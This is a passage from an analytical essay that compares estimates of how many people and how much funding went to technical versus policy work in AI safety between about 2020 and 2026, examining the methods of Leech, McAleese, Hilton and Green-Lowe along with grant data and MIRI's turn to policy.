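Their choice of rule would change the technical share as well as which papers are on the list. Including robustness and verification papers from ordinary university groups adds to the technical side. Applying the motivation test strictly removes technical papers, which lowers the technical share unless the test removes at least as large a fraction of the policy papers. I think Steinhardt had the stronger argument on consistency, but Riedel's rule was more practical for two people without technical training in the field.

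### Leech's estimate of academic work

Earlier in 2020, Gavin Leech had made the much broader argument, in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, that the usual figures for the field, including Farquhar's, were too low because they left out academics working on related problems for other reasons. For example, making a system robust to noise is useful to someone selling it and may also help make a far more capable system safe.

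Leech started from an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and then estimated the fraction of their work that was relevant:

relevant fraction = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Here C is the fraction of AI work aimed at capabilities, and S is the fraction aimed at short-term safety. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem. Leech then cut the result by 80 per cent, assuming that a unit of related academic work achieves a fifth as much as a unit of work aimed directly at advanced AI.

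In an invented example with 90,000 academics, C at 90 per cent, S at 2 per cent, CS at 5 per cent and SL at 10 per cent, the relevant fraction is 0.65 per cent, or 585 people. The discount reduces them to the equivalent of 117. The estimate is proportional to SL, the parameter people disagree about most, because SL multiplies both terms. If SL is 1 per cent instead of 10, the estimate is about 12.

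Leech concluded that academics contributed at least about as much as the self-identified safety community, which includes FHI, MIRI and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. The estimates ranged so widely that Leech told readers not to trust the averages, and later wrote in the comments that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

Buck Shlegeris, a researcher who had worked at MIRI, gave Leech about a 30 per cent chance of being roughly right. Shlegeris thought that alignment needed focused attention, that people trying to do something else would rarely solve its core problems, and that the community did about 70 per cent of the valuable work. Leech's own examples gave some support to this view. Leech listed nine academic contributions from about two decades, and two from the community in 2019 alone that Leech considered more significant. Leech replied that the nine were only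 those found without a systematic search. Another commenter found it plausible that research done without the long-term problem in mind was anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent less useful. With the invented inputs above, a 10 per cent reduction gives 527 people and a 98 per cent reduction gives 12.

Todd raised a different objection, that almost every cause gets help from neighbouring fields. Counting such help only for AI safety would make it look less neglected than other problems when it might not be.

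Leech counted only technical academics, leaving out social scientists and others whose work bears on AI policy. Adding Leech's academics to the count would therefore skew the split towards technical research. In a community of 100 people, half of them technical, adding the equivalent of 117 academics would raise the technical share from 50 to 77 per cent.

### The count of 300

Leech also tried to count the people in the community and arrived at about 300. In June 2022, Leech cited this count to argue that tlevin's estimate of 100 to 200 full-time technical researchers was a serious undercount. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, pointed out that the 300 included strategy and policy people, who by Leech's own estimate made up about half of the field in 2020. Halving the count, as Leech should have done before comparing it with tlevin's estimate, gives about 150, the middle of tlevin's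 range.

Commenters also found that several entries looked too high, a problem that halving does not correct. Leech counted 34 people at FHI, where tlevin counted four in the AI safety research group. Leech also counted 40 at MIRI, which listed nine on its research page, and 41 at CHAI, whose entire staff was 24. Some of the difference arose because FHI and MIRI had both shrunk in the two years between the counts. Leech had also included doctoral students at CHAI and people in an FHI research programme that he expected to grow but which did not. For MIRI, he had relied on people with connections there, who said that its staff page was incomplete.

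Even so, Leech's figure of one half is the closest thing to a contemporary estimate of the share of people doing non-technical work in 2020. It is well above the non-technical share of spending in Farquhar's table for 2016, which was 29 per cent, and somewhat above the 35 to 43 per cent of people that this spending implies.

### New policy institutions

Some of that increase may be real, because non-technical work gained two substantial institutions in these years. One was Dafoe's programme at FHI, now the Centre for the Governance of AI. Riedel and Deibel have no separate entry for it, so while it was part of FHI, its papers would have been listed under FHI with those of the technical researchers.

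The other, CSET, launched in 2019 with $55m over five years from Open Philanthropy, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. That averages $11m a year, nearly six times all the non-technical spending in Farquhar's table for 2016 and more than Farquhar forecast for the entire field in 2017.

The number of people doing policy work was still small. Locke_USA, a commenter on tlevin's post who had worked in policy for more than three years, guessed, without much confidence, that only about 25 people were doing relevant, high-quality AI policy work in mid-2022. The guess excludes academic strategy research and all of FHI's non-technical researchers.

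It is unclear how much of CSET belongs in a count of AI safety. tlevin described it as a national security think tank that studies risks from AI, and Leech counted only 5.8 people there. If an employee cost $200,000 a year, $11m would pay for 55, so Leech's figure would be about a tenth of the budget. Adding the whole $11m to Farquhar's spending for 2016 would cut the technical share from 71 to 27 per cent, while adding a tenth of it would cut the share only to 60. Neither figure is an estimate for 2019, because technical spending had also grown by then, but they show how much the share could depend on how a single grant is classified.

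## The first headcounts to separate the two sides, 2022 to January 2023

In 2022 Stephen McAleese and Benjamin Hilton each made separate estimates of the numbers of technical and non-technical workers in AI safety. By January 2023 both had arrived at a total of about 400 people, three quarters of them technical. McAleese listed organisations and estimated how many researchers each one had. Hilton, of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, averaged three estimates, including McAleese's, so the two results are not independent. Hilton's other two estimates put the technical share at 56 and 85 per cent.

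### McAleese's list

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, which McAleese published on 28 September 2022, counts people working to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, so it excludes work on self-driving cars or biased algorithms. Technical research includes machine learning experiments and conceptual work, such as work on getting a model to reveal what it knows. Non-technical research includes governance, policy and "meta-level work", and McAleese gives the post itself as an example of meta-level work. The post uses "researcher" for anyone working on AI safety, including engineers and analysts, and counts them in full-time equivalents (FTE).

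McAleese trusted organisations' own staff pages most, then people who worked there, and lastly publications and LinkedIn. For DeepMind, McAleese counted the different people who had written papers that the company tagged as safety research. For OpenAI, McAleese first had to decide which papers were about safety. McAleese estimated that each company had 20 technical safety researchers, with a range of 5 to 60 at DeepMind and 5 to 50 at OpenAI. The ranges are wide because someone who helped with one safety paper may spend the rest of the year on something else.

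| | Entries | Sum of estimates | Sum of lower bounds | Sum of upper bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 22 | 277 | 99 | 558 |
| Non-technical | 13 | 86 | 41 | 203 |
| Both | 35 | 363 | 140 | 761 |

The technical share is 277 out of 363, or 76 per cent. McAleese rounded the figures to 300 technical, 100 non-technical and 400 in total, which makes the share 75 per cent. McAleese's 2025 count uses these rounded figures for 2022.

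McAleese was more confident in the technical figure because more time had gone into it and technical research is easier to define. The true numbers could be higher on both sides, since the list probably missed some organisations. In December 2022 a reader named two missing technical groups, one in Prague and one at Carnegie Mellon University. McAleese added them in February 2023, counting five people in total.

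### Eighty people with no listed employer

The largest entry on the technical list is "Other", with 80 people, or 29 per cent of the technical total. The next largest is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, with 25.

The row replaced a count of everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Thomas Kwa pointed out in the comments that most people who posted there already appeared elsewhere on the list, such as Paul Christiano at the Alignment Research Center and Yudkowsky at MIRI. McAleese then counted only people who had posted in roughly the past six months and did not work for a listed organisation. They included independent researchers, master's and doctoral students, and people in training programmes such as SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. By Kwa's recollection, SERI MATS alone had 31 fellows that summer.

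Counting all 80 as full-time seems generous. In 2020 Leech found 94 people who had posted on the forum since late 2018, and knew of only 37 who worked on safety full time. At the same rate, about 31 of the 80 would be full-time, which would lower McAleese's technical total to 228 and the technical share to 73 per cent.

McAleese looked for unaffiliated policy researchers on Google Scholar, where about 45 profiles had the tag "AI governance". About 8 of those belonged to people who were not at a listed organisation, so McAleese entered 10. The technical list was easier to get onto, since a student could qualify by posting on a forum. It has 80 unaffiliated people for every 197 at listed organisations. The same ratio on the non-technical side would give 31 unaffiliated people instead of 10 and lower the technical share to 72 per cent.

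The 197 people at listed technical organisations fall within tlevin's June range of 100 to 200. Much of the apparent growth between the two counts may therefore come from people tlevin did not include.

### What the ranges mean

McAleese gave each organisation a 95 per cent interval, meaning a range that should contain the true number 95 times out of 100. The overall ranges, 99 to 558 and 41 to 203, come from adding up the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately, so they are not 95 per cent intervals for the totals.

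Suppose two organisations each have an estimate of 10 and a range of 5 to 15. Adding the bounds gives a range of 10 to 30 for the pair. But the total can only be as low as 10 if both estimates are far too high at once, which is much less likely than one of them being too high. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the distances from the estimate to the bound combine like this:

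combined distance = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

Here each w is the distance for one organisation. For the two organisations together, the distance is √(5² + 5²), or about 7, so the total ranges from 13 to 27.

Applying the same formula to McAleese's entries, separately above and below the estimates, gives roughly 200 to 375 technical researchers and 70 to 130 non-technical ones. These ranges are approximate because many of the ranges for individual entries are lopsided. Most of the remaining uncertainty on the low side of the technical total comes from the "Other" row, which could be anywhere from 15 to 150.

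The errors are probably not independent, though, because one person made all the estimates with one idea of what counts as safety work. If that idea was too generous, every estimate is too high. If the errors were perfectly correlated, adding the bounds would be correct, so a proper interval lies somewhere between the narrow range and the wide one. Neither range accounts for organisations that McAleese missed.

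The summed bounds are almost useless for estimating the technical share. Combining the lowest technical figure with the highest non-technical one gives 33 per cent, and the opposite combination gives 93 per cent. Treating the errors as independent narrows the range to about 66 to 82 per cent.

### The argument about policy researchers

McAleese's first version gave a total of about 93 non-technical researchers. Within hours a commenter called Mauricio replied that the figure should be about 55, arguing that several of the organisations employed few or no researchers focused on AI safety. McAleese answered that "your estimate seems more accurate than mine" and revised the list over the next few days, but the total fell only to 86.

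| Entry | First list | Mauricio | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | 10 | 0 | removed |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 5 | 0 | removed |
| GoodAI | 10 | a few at most | moved to technical |
| Epoch AI | 10 | about 3 | 4 |
| CSET | 10 | a few | 10 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 10 | a few, with the next row | 4 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 5 | see above | 3 |
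| Future of Life Institute | 5 | a few at most | 4 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| DeepMind | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rethink Priorities | none | 8 | 8 |
| Open Philanthropy | none | 5 | 5 |
| Other | none | none | 10 |
| Three unchanged entries | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| **Total** | 93 | about 55 | 86 |

The revisions removed 40 people and added 33. Mauricio had already allowed for 13 of the additions, at Rethink Priorities and Open Philanthropy. Another 10 were at OpenAI and DeepMind. After Zach Stein-Perlman commented that OpenAI had more than five non-technical researchers, McAleese doubled the figure for each company to 10, with low confidence and a range of 1 to 20. The last 10 came from the new "Other" row, which Mauricio thought should be about 4.

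The two disagreed most persistently about CSET. McAleese kept the estimate at 10 because CSET seemed to have a core group of about five researchers and 20 to 30 others, and had already published more than 20 pieces that year, about half on AI governance. Mauricio had heard from a good source that well under 10 of its researchers focused on safety. Leech's 2020 figure of 5.8 is closer to Mauricio's view, but neither commenter published a list of names.

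Some of the disagreement was about who counted as a "researcher". Mauricio saw the Future of Life Institute as mainly a policy and field-building organisation and found about two researchers on its team page. McAleese counted five people there who worked on AI policy and governance. They could both be right, because Mauricio was counting researchers and McAleese was counting people who do policy work. Stein-Perlman said AI Impacts had exactly five people, but McAleese found two researchers and two support staff on its website and left the estimate at three.

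Using Mauricio's 55 would raise the technical share from 76 to 83 per cent. That is probably too high, since Mauricio arrived at 55 before the discussion of OpenAI and unaffiliated researchers. Adding 10 for the two companies and Mauricio's 4 for "Other" gives 69 and a technical share of 80 per cent. The difference matters more for estimating the number of policy researchers, because McAleese's rounded figure of 100 is nearly twice Mauricio's 55.

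McAleese moved all 10 people at GoodAI, a Czech AI company, to the technical list after Mauricio pointed out that its research plans did not mention public policy or governance. The move had a large effect for a single entry. Without it, the final technical share would have been 74 per cent.

### The first 80,000 Hours figure

A month before McAleese's post, Hilton (2022) estimated in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* that about 300 people were working directly on the problem. About two thirds of them, or about 200, did technical research, and the other 100 or so did strategy research, policy research or advocacy.

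Hilton went through the organisations in AI Watch, Rice's register of people in the field, and estimated the proportion of people listed at each who worked directly on existential risk from AI. This took three or four hours. Hilton gave a 90 per cent interval of 100 to 1,500 people and warned of gaps, double counting and out-of-date entries in the register.

One reader asked why the count was still only 300 people after AI had been a top priority of effective altruists for most of a decade. Hilton replied that the definition was strict. It excluded everyone at 80,000 Hours, including Hilton while writing the article, though Hilton thought that people who did not work directly on safety also did a lot of relevant work. McAleese's definition would have included the hours McAleese spent on the post.

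The number 300 soon caused confusion because people used it for different counts. Todd commented on McAleese's post that his latest estimate, in a footnote to an introduction to effective altruism, was 300 technical researchers, and that it was more likely too high than too low. Another commenter, jskatt, took the same introduction to mean 300 people working on AI safety. By Hilton's split, a total of 300 people would include only 200 technical researchers.

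### Three estimates and their average

In January 2023 Hilton explained the new estimate that 80,000 Hours had published on its website in December. It put the number of people working directly on AI safety at about 400, with a 90 per cent interval of 200 to 1,000, and the share doing technical research at about three quarters.

Hilton tried to count only time spent on existential risk from AI. The count included researchers, engineers and other staff who seemed to work directly on safety or governance. It left out people working on other harms from AI, even where their work might indirectly reduce existential risk, and people trying to prevent wars between great powers or improve how institutions make decisions.

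For the first estimate, Hilton returned to AI Watch and this time judged each organisation's FTE from the staff and researchers listed there for 2022 and overall. For the second, Hilton adapted Leech's 2020 model of academic work relevant to safety, split its organisations into technical and governance groups, and added an allowance for academics outside computer science. The third was McAleese's list with a few organisations reclassified.

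| Method | Technical FTE (90% range) | Governance and strategy FTE (90% range) | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) | 56% |
| Leech's model | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) | 85% |
| McAleese's list | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) | 77% |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 | 74% |

To combine the three, Hilton took their geometric mean, which means multiplying them together and taking the cube root:

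technical = ∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312

governance and strategy = ∛(151 × 100 × 81) ≈ 107

The total is 419, which Hilton published as around 400, and technical workers make up close to three quarters of it. The technical figure, 312, is a geometric mean. An ordinary average would have given 348, because a single large estimate raises it more. A geometric mean suits estimates that may be wrong by a multiple, since it treats double the true number and half the true number as equally far off.

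Hilton describes the non-technical quarter as a mixture of strategy research, other governance research and advocacy, but none of the three methods gives a separate number for advocates.

### Why the methods disagree

The technical figure from Leech's model is high because it includes academic computer scientists working on related problems. Hilton's range for the result is by far the widest in the table, with an upper bound almost 15 times the lower one. Governance comes to only 100, even with Hilton's allowance for academics in other subjects.

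Without this method, the geometric means are 229 technical workers and 111 others, a technical share of 67 per cent. Leaving out AI Watch instead gives 81 per cent, and leaving out McAleese's list gives 73 per cent. The published three quarters therefore depends heavily on including academics who may never have thought of themselves as working on AI safety. A figure closer to two thirds is probably better for measuring only people who identify with the field. Giving less weight to the estimates with wider ranges would lower the technical share only slightly, to 73 per cent.

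AI Watch has 196 technical people, 71 fewer than McAleese's list. A likely reason is that AI Watch counts by organisation and so misses independent researchers. Without its "Other" row, McAleese's list has 197. The AI Watch register was also incomplete. In November 2022 jskatt could not find several well-known alignment researchers in it, and Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center and Apart Research, all technical groups on McAleese's list, seemed to be missing too.

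The difference in governance is harder to explain. AI Watch gives 151 people and McAleese's list 81, even though jskatt could not find the Centre for the Governance of AI in AI Watch either. AI Watch may still have listed people who had left, or Hilton may have counted more of the staff at large policy institutes than McAleese did. With 81 governance workers instead of 151, the technical share under the AI Watch method would have been 71 per cent instead of 56.

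These estimates also share data. The first method relied entirely on AI Watch, which was also among the sources for Leech's count of the safety community. Leech also used the list of people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, where McAleese later found the 80 people in the "Other" row. Hilton decided what counted as direct work in all three estimates. An error in the shared sources or in Hilton's judgment could bias all three in the same direction, and averaging them would not remove it.

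The third method also counted people in training programmes, whom Hilton had meant to exclude, because McAleese's "Other" row included them. The technical organisations on McAleese's list had only 192 people in total when Hilton made the estimate, so Hilton's 267 must still include most of that row.

The ranges for the third method appear to come from adding up McAleese's bounds for each organisation. Hilton's governance estimate is 5 lower than McAleese's, its lower bound is 5 lower, and its upper bound is 10 lower. These differences equal McAleese's estimate and bounds for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which Hilton had presumably reclassified. Hilton calls the result a 90 per cent interval, but McAleese presented the bounds for each organisation as 95 per cent intervals, and adding them up does not produce a 90 or 95 per cent interval for the total.

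### From 300 to 400

80,000 Hours raised its estimate from about 300 people in August 2022 to about 400 in December, and the technical share from two thirds to three quarters. Hilton wrote that the change reflected what was hopefully a better estimate, not a notable change in the number of researchers. The old figure stayed on the website until 19 December 2022.

| | August 2022 | December 2022 |
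|---|---|---|
| Total | 300 | 400 |
| Technical | about 200 | about 300 |
| Non-technical | about 100 | about 100 |

The revision added about 100 technical workers and almost nobody else. The unrounded figures for December are 312 and 107.

Hilton's second pass through AI Watch found 196 technical workers, about the same as in August, but raised the number of governance workers from about 100 to 151. On its own, this would have lowered the technical share from 67 to 56 per cent. The increase in technical workers came almost entirely from the other two methods. Combining AI Watch with McAleese's list gives 229, and including Leech's model brings the figure to 312, so academics account for most of the increase.

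The two 80,000 Hours estimates are not evidence of growth or of a shift towards technical research, although plotting them as successive years would show both, with growth of a third. Qureshi (2025) explains in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* that the organisation replaced the article containing the estimate that year. Readers who find the old figures elsewhere may not see Hilton's note about the revision.

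### The 800 in complementary roles

Hilton also estimated that about 800 people worked in what 80,000 Hours calls complementary roles, and did not include them in the 400. The original article's examples were operations management, journalism and earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate part of the salary.

The calculation covers a narrower group, support staff at safety organisations. Hilton selected organisations for which AI Watch had enough information, compared the number of researchers at each in 2022 with the number of staff, and used the average ratio to estimate how many support staff went with the researchers in the whole field. The estimate is very imprecise, with a mean of 770 and a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 2,357. It doesn't cover journalists who write about AI risk or people who donate to reduce it, because their numbers can't be estimated from a ratio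 of researchers to staff.

The lower bound of 2 is hard to believe, since MIRI alone had four people running the organisation at the end of 2013. It probably results from assuming that the ratio follows a normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve. A wide enough curve includes cases where nearly all staff are researchers, which leaves almost no support staff.

Hilton did not divide the 770 support staff between technical and governance organisations. Adding them to the 419 direct workers gives a field of about 1,190 people, of whom 312, or 26 per cent, did technical research. If support staff were spread in proportion to researchers, technical organisations would employ about three quarters of the total. That figure would include everyone who worked at those organisations, such as accountants and office managers, and nobody had data to show whether support staff were spread this way.

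## How policy work grew after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2025

When 80,000 Hours first recommended careers in AI governance, there were very few jobs in the field, and most of the work was research on early ideas. By August 2024, governments had held international summits, restricted exports of AI chips and passed a European AI law, and 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) ranked governance above technical safety research as a career. MIRI had announced at the start of that year that it would also prioritize governance over technical research. Grants for governance rose too, but more than half of the rise since 2018 came before ChatGPT.

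### The opening in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot followed early the next year. According to *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, the attention they drew raised interest in regulating AI and made catastrophic risk more prominent. In March 2023 *Time* ran an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to new large training runs, which was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking attendees how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI, whose chief executive Malo Bourgon attended, would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

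Governments also began to set up their own bodies. In April 2023 the UK announced £100m for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley Park summit that November. The United States created a similar institute inside its standards agency, NIST. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds. The EU's AI Act came into force that August, and the new European AI Office had to work out how the Act's rules would apply to general-purpose models.

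New groups formed to lobby for particular rules. The Center for AI Policy, which had ten staff by 2025, met with congressional offices in Washington. The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund worked on SB 1047, a California bill to require developers to assess risks before releasing a model. Open Philanthropy recommended $3m over two years for the Center for Responsible Innovation, which promotes AI issues, develops policy and runs educational programmes.

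Politicians' interest soon faded. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, judged that there was less interest in AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and the Senate forums produced little. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. That year the British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names, becoming the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

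### MIRI's turn

MIRI took more than three years to change its strategy. In December 2020 Soares, then its leader, wrote that the engineering-heavy research programme it began in 2017 had "largely failed". According to MIRI (2024), it began scaling back alignment research around that time and began moving into communications and governance in 2023. It announced the new strategy at the start of 2024.

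MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons for pursuing policy work. Its staff had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse.

MIRI's new aim is to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (Duleba, 2024, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*). Its charitable status limits how far it can campaign for this itself, so it works with organisations that can campaign more freely.

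One MIRI staff member disagreed on the record, accepting a short push on policy but arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. The staff member wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as research on safety standards, and thought scientific advisers and decision-makers at AI companies needed stronger technical evidence more than the public needed philosophical arguments. A reader of the announcement was harsher, predicting that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research.

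MIRI kept some technical people working on policy. Its governance team studies questions such as how to monitor the chips used for frontier AI and has drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. Its communications team had about seven full-time staff at the end of 2025, including Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was a bestseller that autumn. MIRI still supported a small amount of alignment research (MIRI, 2025).

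The middle projection for its 2026 budget has $3.2m for outreach, $2.6m for operations and $2.3m for research. Most of the research money pays for governance work on how to stop AI development. Classifying it all as technical research because of its label would overstate technical research, putting it at more than a quarter of the budget.

Grant records would also fail to show when MIRI shifted towards policy. MIRI held no fundraiser between 2019 and late 2025 because it was spending earlier gifts, including $15.6m from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4m from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, in 2021. MIRI was known for alignment research when it received those gifts, but some of the money probably paid for communications and policy later. A database that labels each gift by the recipient's work at the time would show technical funding in 2021 and no policy funding in 2024.

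At the end of 2024 MIRI did not know whether its old supporters would fund the new work, but many did. In the December 2025 fundraiser, 155 returning donors gave 62 per cent of the $1.8m from individuals. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that a matching grant brought the total to $3.4m, short of the $6m target. Early in 2026 MIRI received a further $10m from Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder behind Open Philanthropy, and $2.9m from an anonymous donor.

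### Why 80,000 Hours changed its ranking

80,000 Hours gave nine reasons for moving governance to the top of its list in August 2024. It said, among other things, that the number of governance jobs was growing particularly fast, that governments seemed more willing to act than a few years earlier, and that it had become clearer that policy staff inside AI companies could affect how the technology developed. It also said that governance was the less developed field and that companies had begun to lobby against rules meant to reduce risk.

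Other reasons for policy work concerned what technical research could not do alone. If researchers found a way to prevent catastrophic misalignment, somebody would probably still have to make sure every developer used it. Policy might also slow AI development enough to give researchers time to find such a method. And alignment would not prevent all the harms that 80,000 Hours worried about, such as deliberate misuse, a lasting totalitarian regime or the suffering of digital minds.

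The two remaining reasons were that experts had become enthusiastic about technical governance and that 80,000 Hours knew of many people with strong technical records who had chosen to work on policy. When such people move into policy, the technical share of the headcount falls if people are classified by the aim of their work, but not if they are classified by skill.

The ranking is about where one more person would do the most good, so it is not evidence that governance had become the larger field. The argument that governance was less developed suggests it was still the smaller one. 80,000 Hours also thought technical research would remain the best choice for many people. It published the new ranking in the week that California's legislature passed SB 1047, about a month before the governor vetoed it.

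### What the grants add up to

A dataset from 2026 lists 323 events in the history of AI safety between 2005 and June 2026, such as foundings, papers, summits and grants. It gives these totals for governance funding:

| Year | Governance grants ($m) |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 |
| 2021 | 3.6 |
| 2022 | 10.3 |
| 2023 | 18.4 |

Funding grew faster in 2022, when it nearly tripled to $10.3m, than in 2023, when it rose by 79 per cent. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so 2022 was almost over by then. The person who compiled the dataset describes the increase in funding as a 46-fold rise and an explosion after ChatGPT.

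Technical safety received $24.6m in 2023, or 57 per cent of these grants, though that share depends a good deal on what the two totals leave out.

The series above omits CSET's five-year grant because the dataset assigns each grant to the year the funder made it, and the series skips 2019, when CSET received the grant. Adding one year's worth of it, $11m, to governance in 2023 lowers the technical share to 46 per cent. Adding only a tenth of that $11m, roughly the part of CSET that Leech counted as AI safety, leaves the share at 56 per cent.

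The totals, which add up to $43.0m, may also cover little more than one funder. McAleese's overview of AI safety funding, updated in January 2025, estimates that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the field about $46m and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30m. The $43.0m therefore cannot include all the grants from both.

It also excludes research that companies pay for themselves. McAleese estimated this spending by multiplying the size of each safety team by a typical salary and roughly doubling the result to cover other costs. The total for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture was about $32m a year, with a range of $19m to $54m. Adding $32m to the technical side raises its share from 57 to 75 per cent, and using the ends of the range gives 70 to 81 per cent. These shares are somewhat too high, because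 McAleese made no matching estimate for the companies' policy staff.

Government money is even harder to classify as technical or policy work. The dataset itemises $763.6m in grants over all years. The largest category is field-building, at $326.1m, which includes the British taskforce. Another $96.7m is for evaluations, which the dataset counts as technical safety. More than two thirds of that is for the Canadian and Australian safety institutes and the European AI Office, so money that governments committed in response to political concern about AI raises the technical total. Some of these figures are announced budgets, not spending, with Canada's covering five years and Australia's four.

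The dataset also has gaps. It lists only $1.04m of interpretability grants across all years, but McAleese's overview includes a single $2.6m interpretability grant from Open Philanthropy to the research group EleutherAI in November 2023.

Governance accounts for 26 of the 82 events other than grants recorded between 2024 and mid-2026, about a third. The compiler warns that such counts reflect how much somebody collected, not how much work people did. Summits and laws are easy to find in official records, and the compiler searched recent years far more thoroughly than early ones. The period from 2005 to 2013 has only nine events, two thirds of them in foundations and strategy, and finding one more event of another kind would lower that share to 60 per cent.

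### Funders' own figures after 2023

Figures for what Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, spent in 2024 differ widely. Its grants database shows about $28m for technical safety, according to the 2026 dataset, while the foundation itself had said about $50m. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168m, but that figure also includes security and field-building.

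The lowest figure is hard to believe because Berger reports that the technical team spent roughly $25m in 2024 on better tests of what AI agents can do, which would leave about $3m for all its other technical work. Berger adds that the database generally omits money the foundation advises other donors to give.

The broadest figure cannot be used instead to calculate the technical share, because it includes field-building, which can mean training policy researchers as well as engineers. Coefficient Giving's total for the same group of activities more than doubled to $351m in 2025, and the foundation expects to commit over $1bn in 2026. This is strong evidence that the field is growing, but the foundation does not say how much of the money goes to technical research.

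The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* has the same limitation. It collects figures for 11 funders, many of them estimates, and the five with the most money are these:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m |

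The bulletin's figure for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is $49m higher than the foundation's own because the bulletin added up public grants from two of the foundation's funds, which may not cover the same work.

The largest grants that Coefficient Giving named in 2026 are mostly for technical work. They include $160m for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70m over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. Epoch AI, a forecasting group, will receive $68m over three years. These few grants don't show how the total of more than $1bn is split between technical and policy work, but they are a reason not to assume that money kept moving towards policy after 2023. Coefficient Giving was also recruiting for policy work in Washington, and Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* describes US policy advocacy as an underfunded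 priority that it supported in 2025.

### Green-Lowe's count

Jason Green-Lowe, of the Center for AI Policy, argued that much of the funding for AI governance went to the wrong work. His 2025 series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, called for more political advocacy. For one post, he counted the people working on AI governance in the United States and found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

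Green-Lowe sorted people by job title, using organisations' websites and, to a lesser extent, LinkedIn. He put researchers, fellows and policy analysts in one group, and government relations staff, communications directors and engagement specialists in the other. He divided managers between the groups according to what their staff did, or evenly if he could not tell. He also included support staff, such as fundraisers and operations staff, dividing them in proportion to each organisation's work, whereas Hilton counted only direct workers.

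Green-Lowe left out technical alignment researchers, most students, professors with no tie to a policy or advocacy group, and organisations devoted to recruitment, fundraising or conferences. He also excluded government employees because they are not supposed to promote particular policies, although McAleese's 2025 list counts staff at several government bodies. People qualified only if they seemed to support some active governance of AI, which Green-Lowe decided by what he called a snap judgment of each person's biography. They did not have to think of themselves as working on AI safety.

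Three of his exclusions noticeably affect the ratio. He omitted his own organisation's ten staff because most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund it and he expected the staff to lose their jobs. He left out Epoch AI's 22 staff to keep the estimate conservative. He also omitted researchers at British organisations, including 64 at the three he names, because he counted only work on the United States.

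| Version of the count | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| With his own ten staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| With Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| With the 64 British researchers | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |

The British group includes 20 people at Apollo Research, whose staff McAleese counted as technical, so adding the two totals could count some people twice.

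Researchers clearly outnumber advocates in every version, but readers cannot check the individual entries because Green-Lowe did not publish his list. He withheld it because many policy groups value discretion. Some present themselves as mainstream think tanks that cover many subjects, and others want to avoid attacks from politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz. He thought this secrecy was a mistake, since a group that successfully hides its interest in AI risk gives officials no reason to call it in an emergency. He still kept the list private because he expected it to distract readers from his argument, but he offered to show it to people with a good reason to see it.

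Green-Lowe's total of about 258 people is far above the 100 or so non-technical workers that McAleese and Hilton had each estimated for the whole world in 2022. Some of the difference must be growth, but Green-Lowe also defined the field more loosely and included support staff, so the two figures cannot be used to calculate a growth rate.

### Two kinds of policy work

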